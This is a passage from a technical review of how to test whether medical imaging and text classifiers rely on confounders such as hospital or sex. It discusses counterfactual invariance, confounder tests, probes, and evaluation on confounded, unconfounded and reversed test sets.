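Suppose a classifier predicts "sick" for men at hospital 1 and women at hospital 0, and "healthy" for everyone else. If men make up half of the sick patients and half of the healthy patients at each hospital, the classifier predicts "sick" for half the patients in each of these four groups, so its predictions are independent of the hospital given the diagnosis. Yet moving any patient to the other hospital would reverse that patient's prediction. This classifier is useless, but a more realistic one might diagnose clear cases correctly and behave this way on doubtful ones.

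Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out how much the data leave open. In their simplest example, applied here to a yes-or-no prediction, let p be the share of patients for whom the model predicts "healthy", the same at both hospitals. Let λ be the share for whom it would predict "healthy" wherever they went. The share of patients whose prediction would survive a move is then

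P(f(X(0)) = f(X(1))) = 1 − 2p + 2λ

The data determine p but not λ, which can lie anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. At p = 0.5, the share of stable predictions can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. At p = 0.9, it must be at least 80 percent, but only because the model gives most patients the same answer. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence by itself sets no lower limit on this share.

The difference matters in use because the man-and-woman classifier's error stays constant when the disease rates at the hospitals change. If hospital 1 began to admit mostly men, the classifier would classify most of that hospital's patients as sick.

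Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. For discrete variables, Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost every causal model the invariant functions use only variables that U does not affect. If the scanner affects every pixel, only a constant predictor is invariant. One exception is a pixel with the value 0 or 1 to which hospital 1 adds exactly 2, because adding 2 doesn't change whether the value is odd or even. If hospital 1 sometimes added 1 instead, the exception would disappear. The proof does not cover continuous variables, but it is a reason to measure how many predictions change, and by how much, instead of checking whether any do.

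### How the representation fits in

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, distinguish two ways U can be absent from the representation φ(X). Because the network computes its prediction f(X) from φ(X) alone, unconditional independence, φ(X) ⊥ U, implies f(X) ⊥ U, and independence within each class, φ(X) ⊥ U | Y, implies f(X) ⊥ U | Y. Therefore, only independence within each class leads to constant error.

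Neither version implies counterfactual invariance, and either can conflict with it. Suppose the sick patients in one group mostly have severe disease and those in another mostly have mild disease. To give both groups the same distribution of φ(X), the network must map a severe case from the first group and a milder case from the second to the same φ(X), which it can do only by using group membership. Two patients with equally severe disease may then receive different predictions, even though nobody could infer their groups from φ(X).

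### Hard cases

| Model | Counterfactual invariance | Conditional independence | Constant error | φ(X) ⊥ U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if φ(X) is constant too |
| Diagnoses perfectly, disease commoner in one group | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encodes the hospital but does not use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicts "sick" for men at hospital 1 and women at hospital 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the layer |

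A model that makes the same prediction for every patient can pass every test for bias, but it is useless for diagnosis. A debiasing method that damages the data badly enough will push a model towards such constant predictions, so a test for bias means little without a measure of how well the model performs its task.

A perfect classifier fails the last test when the groups differ in prevalence. If a disease affects 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, a perfect classifier flags 30 and 10 percent, so its output alone gives some information about the group. A model with φ(X) ⊥ U has to flag the same share of both groups. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 20 percentage points. A model that flagged 20 percent of each group would miss at least a third of the patients in the first group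 and raise false alarms in the second. Petersen and colleagues give breast cancer in women and men as an example of a difference that no model should erase. The conflict disappears on test data in which both groups have the same prevalence.

Conditional independence also has a drawback here. Suppose an X-ray sign appears in 80 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy patients in both groups, and a model's score depends only on the sign. A patient with the sign has a 63 percent chance of having the disease in a group where 30 percent are sick, but a 31 percent chance in a group where 10 percent are sick. The model gives both patients the same score, so it is poorly calibrated for at least one group. Leaving U out loses useful information if the difference in prevalence is biological and stable, but it protects the model if the difference comes from referral patterns that may change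 next year.

A network can encode the hospital without using it. It could have two internal values, one for the lung shadow and one for the hospital, and give the hospital value a weight of zero in its prediction. The hospital would then have no effect on any diagnosis, but it could affect diagnoses again if somebody later retrained the final layer on confounded data.

### Testing invariance by editing the input

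The direct test of counterfactual invariance is to make both versions of an input and compare the predictions. This is easy when researchers added the confounder themselves, for example by colouring digits, because they can produce every test image in both colours. The share of predictions that change estimates how far the model is from invariance. For the man-and-woman classifier, that share would be 100 percent.

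With real X-rays, an engineer can cover the metal token or undo the colour inversion, but each edit tests only one clue. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so a model could pass several such tests and still rely on another clue.

Personal characteristics are harder still. Petersen and colleagues ask what a "male version" of a woman's chest X-ray should look like. Sex affects torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how some diseases appear. Someone must decide which of these should change, and whether a correlate such as body mass index should change with them. The test result depends on those decisions as much as on the model.

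### The partial and full confounder tests

Conditional independence can be tested on ordinary data, provided somebody recorded the confounder. Checking whether predictions correlate with the hospital is not enough, because a perfect classifier's predictions will do so whenever the hospitals have different disease rates. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers two tests with opposite starting points:

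- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis f(X) ⊥ U | Y, meaning no confounding bias. A small P value is evidence of bias.
- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis f(X) ⊥ Y | U, meaning that the confounder explains everything the predictions have in common with the label. A small P value is evidence that the model has learned something else too.

The partial test compares the real confounder with shuffled copies. An ordinary shuffle would destroy the link between hospital and diagnosis, which the null hypothesis allows. The test therefore first estimates the distribution of U given Y. It then repeatedly picks pairs of patients and decides at random whether to swap their hospital labels, with odds of

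P(uⱼ | yᵢ) · P(uᵢ | yⱼ) / [P(uᵢ | yᵢ) · P(uⱼ | yⱼ)]

In the 1,000 scans from the previous section, 95 percent of sick patients attended hospital 1 and 95 percent of healthy patients attended hospital 0. The odds of swapping hospital labels are even for two sick patients, but 1 to 361 for a sick patient at hospital 1 and a healthy one at hospital 0. The shuffled copies therefore keep the link between hospital and diagnosis but lose any further link between hospital and the predictions.

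The test computes R², the share of variance that the predictions and the confounder have in common, for the real confounder and for each copy. The P value is the fraction of copies whose R² is at least as large as the real confounder's. The test doesn't require retraining the model or assuming anything about how its predictions are distributed.

The partial test needs a good estimate of the distribution of U given Y. Spisak cites a theorem that no test of conditional independence can limit false alarms for every distribution and still detect dependence. In his simulations, the partial test kept false alarms near the intended 5 percent when the data departed moderately from a bell curve or a straight-line relationship, and failed only under extreme departures. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative, raised too many false alarms even under slight departures.

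Spisak applied the test to models that predict personal traits from functional brain connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One dataset had intelligence scores for 999 people. The other had 866 people, 402 of them with autism. He used two methods to correct the inputs before training. Feature regression removes the part of each input that the confounder predicts, and COMBAT is a method for removing differences between batches of data. The table gives the P values of the partial test.

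| Prediction and confounder | No correction | Feature regression | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, acquisition batch | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age | <0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head motion | <0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Correcting for imaging centre with either COMBAT or feature regression raised the AUC for autism from 0.71 to 0.75, so the usual score was the same for both methods. The partial test still found centre bias after COMBAT but found none after feature regression.

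The P values of 1.0 mean that practically every shuffled copy of the confounder was at least as strongly related to the predictions as the real confounder was. An unbiased model should sometimes give P values in the middle of the range. A value at the top may mean that the correction removed too much, including some of the association that the label itself would produce.

Sinha and Raamana (2025) report that, besides removing too much, a correction can increase the bias, even when it adjusts for a true confounder. Their conference abstract, *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, is based on simulated data. They recommend measuring the bias that remains after each set of adjustments.

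### A large application, and its limits

Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, used both tests on a much larger sample. They trained models on 4,677 brain measurements from 28,088 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study, to predict seven sleep traits such as insomnia and snoring. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.50, the level expected from guessing, and 0.59.

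The partial test found that age and sex influenced the best models for six traits (P < 0.001). The exception was chronotype (whether someone is a morning or an evening person), with P above 0.05. The full test found that age and sex did not completely explain any of the models (P ≤ 0.001).

Raimondo and colleagues also trained models on age and sex alone, and for most traits these did about as well as the models with thousands of brain measurements. The full test had shown that the brain models learned something beyond age and sex, but that extra information was of little use for prediction. In a sample this large, a P value can be tiny even when the effect is too small to matter, so the effect size needs reporting as well.

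### What a non-significant result leaves open

A P value above 0.05 in the partial test, like the one for chronotype, does not show that a model is unbiased, because the test may have had too few cases to detect a bias. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the test detected a confounder that contributed about 4 percent of the variance in the predictions at least 94 percent of the time. With 100 cases, the confounder had to contribute about 12 percent for the test to detect it 75 to 98 percent of the time. Many medical test sets have fewer than 100 positive cases, and the Indiana set in the pneumonia study had 39.

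Even with plenty of data, the standard test can miss some kinds of dependence entirely. Suppose a model gives sick patients an average score of 0.9 at hospital 1 and 0.7 at hospital 0, and healthy patients 0.1 at hospital 1 and 0.3 at hospital 0. It works much better at hospital 1, so conditional independence fails. But if half the patients at each hospital are sick, the average score is 0.5 at both, and R² is zero. Running the test separately for sick and healthy patients would reveal the difference. Spisak's method also accepts other statistics in place of R².

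Passing a test covers only the recorded confounder and the population that supplied the test data. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model with equal error rates on one dataset may not have them on another. An estimate of the remaining difference between hospitals within each diagnosis, with a confidence interval, is more informative than a P value. The interval supports a debiasing claim if it excludes every difference large enough to matter, but not if it includes both zero and a large difference.

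### Probing the representation

A linear probe tests whether a representation contains U. The researcher freezes the trained network, records φ(X) for many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict U from these values. If the classifier predicts U better than chance on new inputs, U is decodable from φ(X).

A probe's chance accuracy is easy to misjudge. In the 1,000 scans, hospital and diagnosis agree in 95 percent of cases, so a probe given only a perfect diagnosis could predict the hospital with 95 percent accuracy, even if the network had learned nothing about hospitals. Probing only patients with the same diagnosis, or using a test set that balances hospital and diagnosis, removes this problem. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may encode the hospital in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

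More surprisingly, successful debiasing can make U easier to decode. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied versions of the language model BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, one sentence usually follows from the other when the two share most of their words, so models learn to rely on the overlap. The debiasing methods were applied during training. A weak model learned the shortcut, and the main model was then trained with less weight on examples that the shortcut could solve.

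Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a probe could detect the overlap. Their measure was compression, which is higher when the probe needs less information to learn the task. After ordinary training on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the model had a compression of 3.2 and an accuracy of 38.9 percent on test pairs where the overlap is misleading. One of the best debiased models reached 75.3 percent on those pairs, and its compression was 4.8. Untuned BERT had a compression of only 1.9. Within one method, stronger debiasing raised compression further.

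Robustness and decodability rose together in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so the figures are rough. The common explanation that a probe merely recovers the predicted label does not seem to account for the pattern, because Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends when they probed each label separately. A model may have to recognise overlap to handle it correctly. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test whether the same pattern appears when engineers correct the data before training.

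Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) later measured both decodability and influence in *When Prompts Interact*. They debiased the language model GPT-2 after training by learning one set of artificial prompt vectors for the task and another for the confounder, then combining the two in varying proportions. At each setting, they used a linear probe to test whether U was decodable. For influence, they took the difference between the average representations of the two confounder groups and calculated how far it pointed in the direction that separates the two predicted labels.

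On clinical notes about drug abuse and on hate speech, the probe stayed accurate at the strongest settings while the influence of U fell, so the information was still there but affected the predictions less. On MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, both measures fell together, which would be expected if the method had weakened the information itself. The results for online comments and Amazon reviews were in between. Sheng and colleagues say that more than one mechanism could produce these patterns.

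The MIMIC result is also weak evidence of successful debiasing, because the model had little predictive skill. Averaged over test sets with different correlations, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57 or 0.55, depending on the training data, whereas a random ranking would score about 0.50. A representation that loses information about the confounder may also have lost much other information. The influence measure can overstate bias too. If U and Y are correlated in the evaluation data, the average representations of the two groups differ partly because their labels differ, so even an unbiased model would show some influence.

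### Several tests on the same models

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant experiments on debiasing before training, reported in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They balanced the training data by weighting each example by P(y) · P(u) / P(y, u), where y is the label and u is the confounder. This produces the same distribution as causal bootstrapping with a recorded confounder. The task was to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and the confounder was the colour of a strip of noise at the top of the image. Each group in the table is one combination of label and confounder value. The equalized-odds gap measures how much predictions differ between confounder values among examples with the same label, with 0 meaning no difference.

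| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst group | Probe accuracy for U | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 99.6% | 0.54 |
| Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
| Balanced, with a second confounder | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 66.5% | 0.09 |
| Balanced, with entangled colour | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 0.55 |

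In the simple case, all the measures agree. After balancing, accuracy on data without the correlation rises from 71.7 to 88.0 percent, the predictions hardly depend on the colour, and the probe does no better than guessing. "Similar data" means data like each model's own training set. The balanced model's training set no longer contains the correlation, so the table does not show how that model would do on confounded images.

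For the third row, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour. The gap for the colour is small, so someone who tested only that might accept the model. But its accuracy falls by 12 percentage points when neither the colour nor the cross predicts the label.

In the last row, the colour of the strip depended on both the label and the confounder, and one colour appeared only when both were 0. Balancing the confounder against the label could not remove the link between colour and label. When the test images lacked this link, the model got every image in one group wrong. Checking the training data alone would not have exposed the failure, because the data were perfectly balanced by the usual count of labels and confounder values.

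## Four test sets and what they can prove

The partial confounder test checks for dependence on the hospital within a single test set. Gowda and colleagues instead vary the correlation between hospital and diagnosis across test sets and compare a model's scores on them. A model that has learned to use the hospital should do well where the training correlation still holds and badly where it doesn't.

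### What each set contains

There are four sets, and no model has access to any of their cases during training or validation:

- The confounded set has the same distribution as the original training data. A high score here may come from the disease, the hospital or both, so it matters mainly as a point of comparison.
- The unconfounded set contains the same hospitals, but the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. It is meant to show how well the model does without the correlation.
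- The reversed set has the opposite correlation. If most sick patients in training came from hospital 1, most of them now come from hospital 0, so a model that relies on the hospital will usually be wrong.
- The unseen-source set is unconfounded data from a hospital that supplied no training data. It is meant to show whether the model copes with a source it has never met.

Gowda and colleagues expect an unbiased model to score about the same on the confounded, unconfounded and reversed sets. They make an exception for the unseen source, because a new hospital may differ in ways that lower any model's score.

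An "unconfounded" test set here can still contain the confounder, as long as it is spread equally over the classes. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested medical image classifiers on one set with artificial shortcuts spread this way and on another with no shortcuts. Every model did significantly better on the images without shortcuts.

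A test set without the confounder can hide a bias completely. Müller and Berens trained a network to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. They applied a filter to some of the scans so that filter and drusen agreed in 95 percent of the training data. With ordinary training, the network's AUC was 0.99 on test scans without the filter, 0.92 when half the scans had the filter regardless of drusen, and 0.74 when the correlation was the reverse of the one in training.

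### What two simple classifiers would score

Suppose that the classes and hospitals are balanced and that the agreement rate q is 0.95 in training. It is then 0.95 in the confounded set, 0.5 in the unconfounded set and 0.05 in the reversed set. Let a be a model's accuracy on patients whose hospital points to the true diagnosis, and c its accuracy on the others. On any of these sets,

Accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · c

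A classifier that uses only the hospital has a = 1 and c = 0. One that uses only the lungs and classifies 75 percent of patients correctly has a = c = 0.75.

| Classifier | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the hospital | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Reads only the lungs | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The formula describes a straight line, so the unconfounded accuracy should lie halfway between the confounded and reversed accuracies. If it differs from that midpoint by more than sampling error, the sets differ in something besides the correlation. The reversed set makes the test more sensitive, because accuracy drops twice as far from the confounded set to the reversed set as it does to the unconfounded set.

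Equal scores on two test sets are weak evidence that a model is unbiased if the sets have similar agreement rates. Müller and Berens also trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder and q at 0.95. After ordinary training, the AUC was 0.79 on the dataset's own test images, 0.79 on a balanced selection of them, and 0.46 on a reversed selection. Sex and effusion are probably only weakly related in the original test images, so balancing them hardly changed the correlation. Oversampling the rare combinations before training raised the three scores to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84.

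A model is prone to using sex as a shortcut in these images because sex is easier to detect than the disease. In *Beyond Invariance* (2022), a simple classifier using features extracted from the same collection of X-rays identified sex with an AUC of 0.973 and effusion with an AUC of 0.861.

### Results on chest X-rays from two hospitals

Gowda and colleagues built a dataset called MIMIC-CXP from two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital. The label was atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and the confounder was the hospital. The researchers set the correlation between label and hospital by choosing which images to include. At q = 0.95, 95 percent of the patients with atelectasis came from Boston and 95 percent of those without it came from Stanford. The unseen source was the NIH collection.

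The table gives the AUCs at that setting. Gowda and colleagues also tried weaker correlations and ran the same comparison on tissue slides (Camelyon17) and satellite images (PovertyMap).

| Scenario | Model | Unconfounded | Reversed | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed confounder | Simple | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| | Informative features | 0.593 | 0.075 | n/a |
| | Upsampling | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
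| | Causal bootstrapping | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Observed confounder with mediator | Simple | 0.590 | 0.171 | 0.654 |
| | Informative features | 0.893 | 0.665 | n/a |
| | Upsampling | 0.748 | 0.758 | 0.749 |
| | Causal bootstrapping | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Hidden confounder with mediator | Causal bootstrapping | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.740 |
| Observed confounder with biased care | Simple | 0.578 | 0.097 | 0.636 |
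| | Informative features | 0.718 | 0.193 | n/a |
| | Upsampling | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| | Causal bootstrapping | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.740 |

In the hidden-confounder scenario, Simple and Informative features have the same scores as in the scenario with an observed confounder and a mediator. Upsampling is impossible when the confounder is hidden.

Simple's AUC of 0.091 on the reversed set is far worse than random. In about 91 percent of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, it gave the healthy patient the higher score. A model that used only the hospital would have scored 0.05. Informative features did slightly worse still when the hospital was its only additional input.

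For upsampling and causal bootstrapping, the unconfounded and reversed scores differ by at most 0.014. The hidden-confounder result is the most impressive, because the reversed score was still 0.739 even though the weights did not use the hospital. But that result depends on a simulated mediator that was designed to meet the front-door criterion.

### Why Simple did better at a hospital it had never seen

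Simple's AUC was higher on the NIH images (0.643) than on unconfounded images from the two hospitals it had trained on (0.581). This looks odd until one considers which patients the AUC compares. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove that an overall AUC is a weighted average of separate AUCs, one for each combination of groups that the sick and the healthy patient can come from. The weights are the shares of such pairs in the test data. With q = 0.95 in training, they are:

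| Hospitals in the pair | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick from Boston, healthy from Stanford | 90.25% | 25% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Both from the same hospital | 9.5% | 50% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Sick from Stanford, healthy from Boston | 0.25% | 25% | 90.25% | 0% |

If Simple ranked nearly every pair in the top row correctly, its scores of 0.581 and 0.091 imply an AUC of about 0.65 for patients from the same hospital, and only about 0.03 for a sick patient from Stanford and a healthy one from Boston. All the NIH pairs come from one source, so the network's AUC there should also be near 0.65 if it performed equally well on those images. In the biased-care scenario, the same calculation gives 0.64, and the NIH score was 0.636. The match is looser in the scenario with a mediator, where the calculation gives about 0.62 and the NIH score was 0.654.

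Unlike the reversed set, the unseen source does not test whether a model relies on the hospital's look. When all the patients come from one hospital, the hospital's look cannot separate the sick from the healthy, so a model can rely on it heavily without scoring worse. The NIH scores do show that the corrected models had learned more about the disease, since their AUC was about 0.74, compared with 0.64 for Simple.

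An unseen source can also share a shortcut with the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that testing on external data alone may therefore fail to expose a bad model. They studied models trained on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from others.

The breakdown by pairs also helps interpret other published scores. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) compute one AUC for cases where the confounder agrees with the label and another for cases where it conflicts. They treat the difference as a sign of bias and call the average of the two AUCs the "balanced-AUC". This average leaves out every pair of cases from the same hospital. For Simple it would be about 0.51, although the AUC on unconfounded data was 0.58.

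### The argument from equal performance

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the two corrections produced unbiased models. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model performs equally well on the confounded, unconfounded and reversed sets.
2. Only reliance on the hospital could make its performance differ between them.
3. Therefore the model does not rely on the hospital.

The conclusion does not follow. By the second step, a difference would prove reliance, but a model might rely on the hospital without producing one. The argument needs a stronger premise, that any reliance on the hospital would change the scores. Makar and D'Amour's proof in the previous section doesn't establish this premise, because it shows that independence implies constant error, and the argument needs constant error to imply independence.

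The first step depends on measurement. With 1,000 patients in each set and accuracies near 75 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two sets extends about 4 percentage points either way, so even identical scores would be compatible with a small difference. The published table of chest X-ray results omits the scores for the confounded set, which appear only in a plot, so a reader can check the first step precisely for only two of the three sets.

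Even the second step is sometimes false if "reliance" means something the model learned from confounded data. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) demonstrates this with a linear model whose single input is the sum of an effect of the disease, an effect of the confounder and noise. Training on unconfounded data gives the model a sensible coefficient, but every test input still contains the confounder's effect, so the error changes with the correlation between disease and confounder in the test data.

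*Beyond Invariance* mentions an even simpler case, in which the input is 1 if either the label or the confounder is 1. For example, an image might be bright if the patient is sick or the hospital has a bright scanner. In unconfounded data, all dark images come from healthy patients, and two thirds of bright images come from sick ones. The best classifier labels every bright image sick, and is wrong only about healthy patients at the hospital with the bright scanner. It scores 97.5 percent on the confounded set, 75 percent on the unconfounded set and 52.5 percent on the reversed set, although its training data had no spurious correlation.

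The predictions in this example do depend on the hospital, so the drop is a reason for caution about using the model, but it does not show that correcting the data failed. A reference model trained on unconfounded data would show the same drop, so comparing the two models can help determine whether the correction is at fault. The problem may be small for rich inputs such as X-rays. If the hospital does not affect the part of the image that carries information about the disease, the best model for uncorrelated data has constant error, according to results collected in *Beyond Invariance*.

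The test sets also show only whether the model uses the confounder in its predictions, not whether it still encodes it. Müller and Berens trained a network to tell low digits from high ones, with stroke thickness as the confounder. After rebalancing, its AUCs were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 on the original, balanced and reversed sets. Another classifier could still identify stroke thickness from the network's internal values 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent after ordinary training.

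Other failures of the argument are easiest to see in invented models with known behaviour:

| Model | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right when the hospital agrees with the diagnosis, 90% when it conflicts | 61.5% | 75% | 88.5% |
| 90% right at one hospital, 50% at the other | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads only the type of scanner, which nobody recorded | 90% | 90% | 90% |

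### A high score with a large drop

The models in the real results are already hard to rank, because the one with the best unconfounded score is not the one with the smallest drop. With an observed confounder and a mediator, Informative features ranked first on the unconfounded set with 0.893, a score helped by the marker it received as an extra input, but it fell to 0.665 on the reversed set. Causal bootstrapping scored 0.745 on the unconfounded set and 0.756 on the reversed set, so it ranks first by drop.

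The two uncorrected models show a similar reversal in the biased-care scenario. Informative features scored higher than Simple on unconfounded data (0.718 versus 0.578) but lost more on the reversed set (0.525 versus 0.481).

Gowda and colleagues say that performance on unconfounded data shows how much a model relies on the confounder. A score of 0.893 is not enough to measure that reliance, because the marker also contributes to the score. The marker is equally reliable in every test set, so the fall to 0.665 shows how strongly the hospital could sway the prediction against good evidence.

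The four sets arguably worked here, since the reversed set showed a dependence that the unconfounded score hid. The remedy is to report the level and the drop separately. Someone choosing a model to use may still care more about the level. If the correlation at a clinic could weaken but never reverse, and the marker were available for every patient, Informative features might be the better choice despite its bias.

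### A good reversed score from over-correction

Gowda and colleagues write that good performance on the reversed set "confirms that the debiasing method has learned an unbiased model". The model in the first row of the table above is a counterexample. Its best score, 88.5 percent, is on the reversed set because it has learned to associate each hospital with the opposite of its usual label.

Resampling can produce such a model if the weights are wrong. Suppose an engineer computes the weights from old records in which hospital and diagnosis agreed in 95 percent of cases, but the two agree in only 85 percent of the images to be resampled. The weights make each conflicting case 19 times as likely to be drawn as an agreeing one. About 77 percent of cases in the new training set then conflict, which reverses the spurious correlation.

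Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a real benchmark that rewards this behaviour. In VQA-CP, a model answers questions about pictures, and the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. For many types, the two distributions are roughly inverted, so if "yes" is the usual answer in the training data, "no" is the usual answer in the test data.

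Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rarer in training. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 83 percent on the test set, higher than any published method in their comparison, and 55 percent on held-out questions from the training distribution. An ordinary trained network scored 43 percent on the test set and 79 percent on the held-out questions. The researchers recommend evaluating the same trained model on both kinds of data.

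The four-set design already includes this recommendation, because Gowda and colleagues also require similar performance across the sets. Scores of 61.5 and 88.5 percent are too far apart to meet that requirement. The over-corrected model is a counterexample only to the claim that a good reversed score is enough. To catch over-correction, an evaluator should report the signed difference between the confounded and reversed scores and treat a large difference in either direction as a failure.

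In the chest X-ray results, upsampling scored 0.010 to 0.014 higher on the reversed set than on the unconfounded set in all three scenarios where it was used. Over-correction would produce a difference in this direction, but these differences are about the same size as the reported uncertainty.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose hospital 0's scans are so blurred that a network correctly classifies only half of the patients there, whether they are sick or healthy. At hospital 1, it correctly classifies 90 percent of each group. Each test set takes half its patients from each hospital, so the network's accuracy is 70 percent on all three sets. If it gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC is also 0.70 on each. Yet its predictions depend on the hospital, because it flags 90 percent of the sick patients at hospital 1 and 50 percent at hospital 0.

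Separating the patients by diagnosis reveals the problem:

| Accuracy on | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| Healthy patients | 52% | 70% | 88% |

As the correlation changes, sick patients move from the good hospital to the bad one and healthy patients move the other way. The changes in accuracy are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average.

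The best fix is to report accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and hospital. *When More is Less* (2023) uses these four groups to judge chest X-ray models trained on data from two hospitals, and finds that adding a second hospital's data can lower worst-group accuracy. The relevant comparison is between patients with the same diagnosis at different hospitals. A difference in accuracy between diagnoses is not evidence of bias, because sick patients may be harder to classify than healthy ones.

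The four group accuracies are enough to calculate the overall accuracy at any correlation between diagnosis and hospital, provided that each group's images stay the same. A single unconfounded test set, broken down into these groups, therefore makes the three overall accuracies redundant. Separate test sets are still useful for checking the calculation, and a fall in overall accuracy is easier to grasp than four group accuracies.

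For AUC, the corresponding breakdown compares sick and healthy patients across hospitals as well as within them. Kallus and Zhou show why comparing within groups is not enough, using data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A model they trained had similar AUCs among Black people (0.737) and white people (0.701). But when it compared a Black person who did not reoffend with a white person who reoffended violently, it ranked the Black person as safer only 60 percent of the time. With the races swapped, it ranked the white person as safer 81 percent of the time.

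Editing each input would expose the dependence of the man-and-woman classifier from the previous section, which group accuracies would still miss. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), the confounder was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion at ten strengths of correlation between view and disease. They then generated a version of every test image with the other view and compared the predictions. As a control, they also flipped, shifted or slightly recoloured the originals, because a classifier might react to any alteration. The method depends on the generator changing the view without changing the signs of disease.

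A defender of the equal-performance argument can fairly say that blurred scans are not a shortcut. The network in this example would stay 70 percent accurate however the disease rates shifted between the hospitals. It therefore has constant error, the property that the three sets measure, but patients at hospital 0 would still be right to object to it.

### Stable and useless

Random guessing scores 50 percent on every set, so it passes this test for bias, as constant predictions passed the tests in the previous section. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) makes the same point about a method that penalises bias during training. Random guessing would satisfy the penalty completely, and a penalty that is too strong may lead the model to give inaccurate answers.

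Partial versions of this failure are harder to notice. One method that Müller and Berens tested on effusion uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy during training to try to separate information about the disease from information about sex. Ordinary training gave AUCs of 0.79 on the original test set and 0.46 on the reversed one, a drop of 0.33. Adding the method gave 0.74 and 0.49, a drop of 0.25. The drop shrank by 0.08, but 0.05 of that came from doing worse on the original set. The other 0.03, the gain on the reversed set, is smaller than the variation between training runs.

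Evaluators therefore need to set a minimum score as well as a maximum drop. Chance is too low a minimum. The confounded baseline's score on unconfounded data is a better one, because a correction that scores below it has made the model worse at the task it was meant to improve. In the chest X-ray results with an observed confounder, causal bootstrapping scores 0.730, well above the 0.581 for Simple, the confounded baseline.

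*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares debiasing methods on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier trained on the same image features with no debiasing.

Gowda and colleagues say that a successfully debiased model will perform well on all the test data, which rules out one that guesses at random. They do not say how well it must perform, but a reference model trained on unconfounded data would help to set the standard.

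### A confounder that nobody recorded

The confounded, unconfounded and reversed sets vary only the correlation that the evaluator knows about. Suppose the type of scanner also predicts the diagnosis, agreeing with it in 90 percent of cases at both hospitals, but nobody recorded which type was used. Selecting patients by hospital and diagnosis doesn't change this correlation, so a network that relies only on scanner type scores 90 percent on all three sets.

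Removing one confounder can make a network depend more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple model that adds up the weights of the features pointing to each label and picks the label with the larger total. Each feature's weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often it points to the right label in training. The features must be independent of one another among patients with the same diagnosis.

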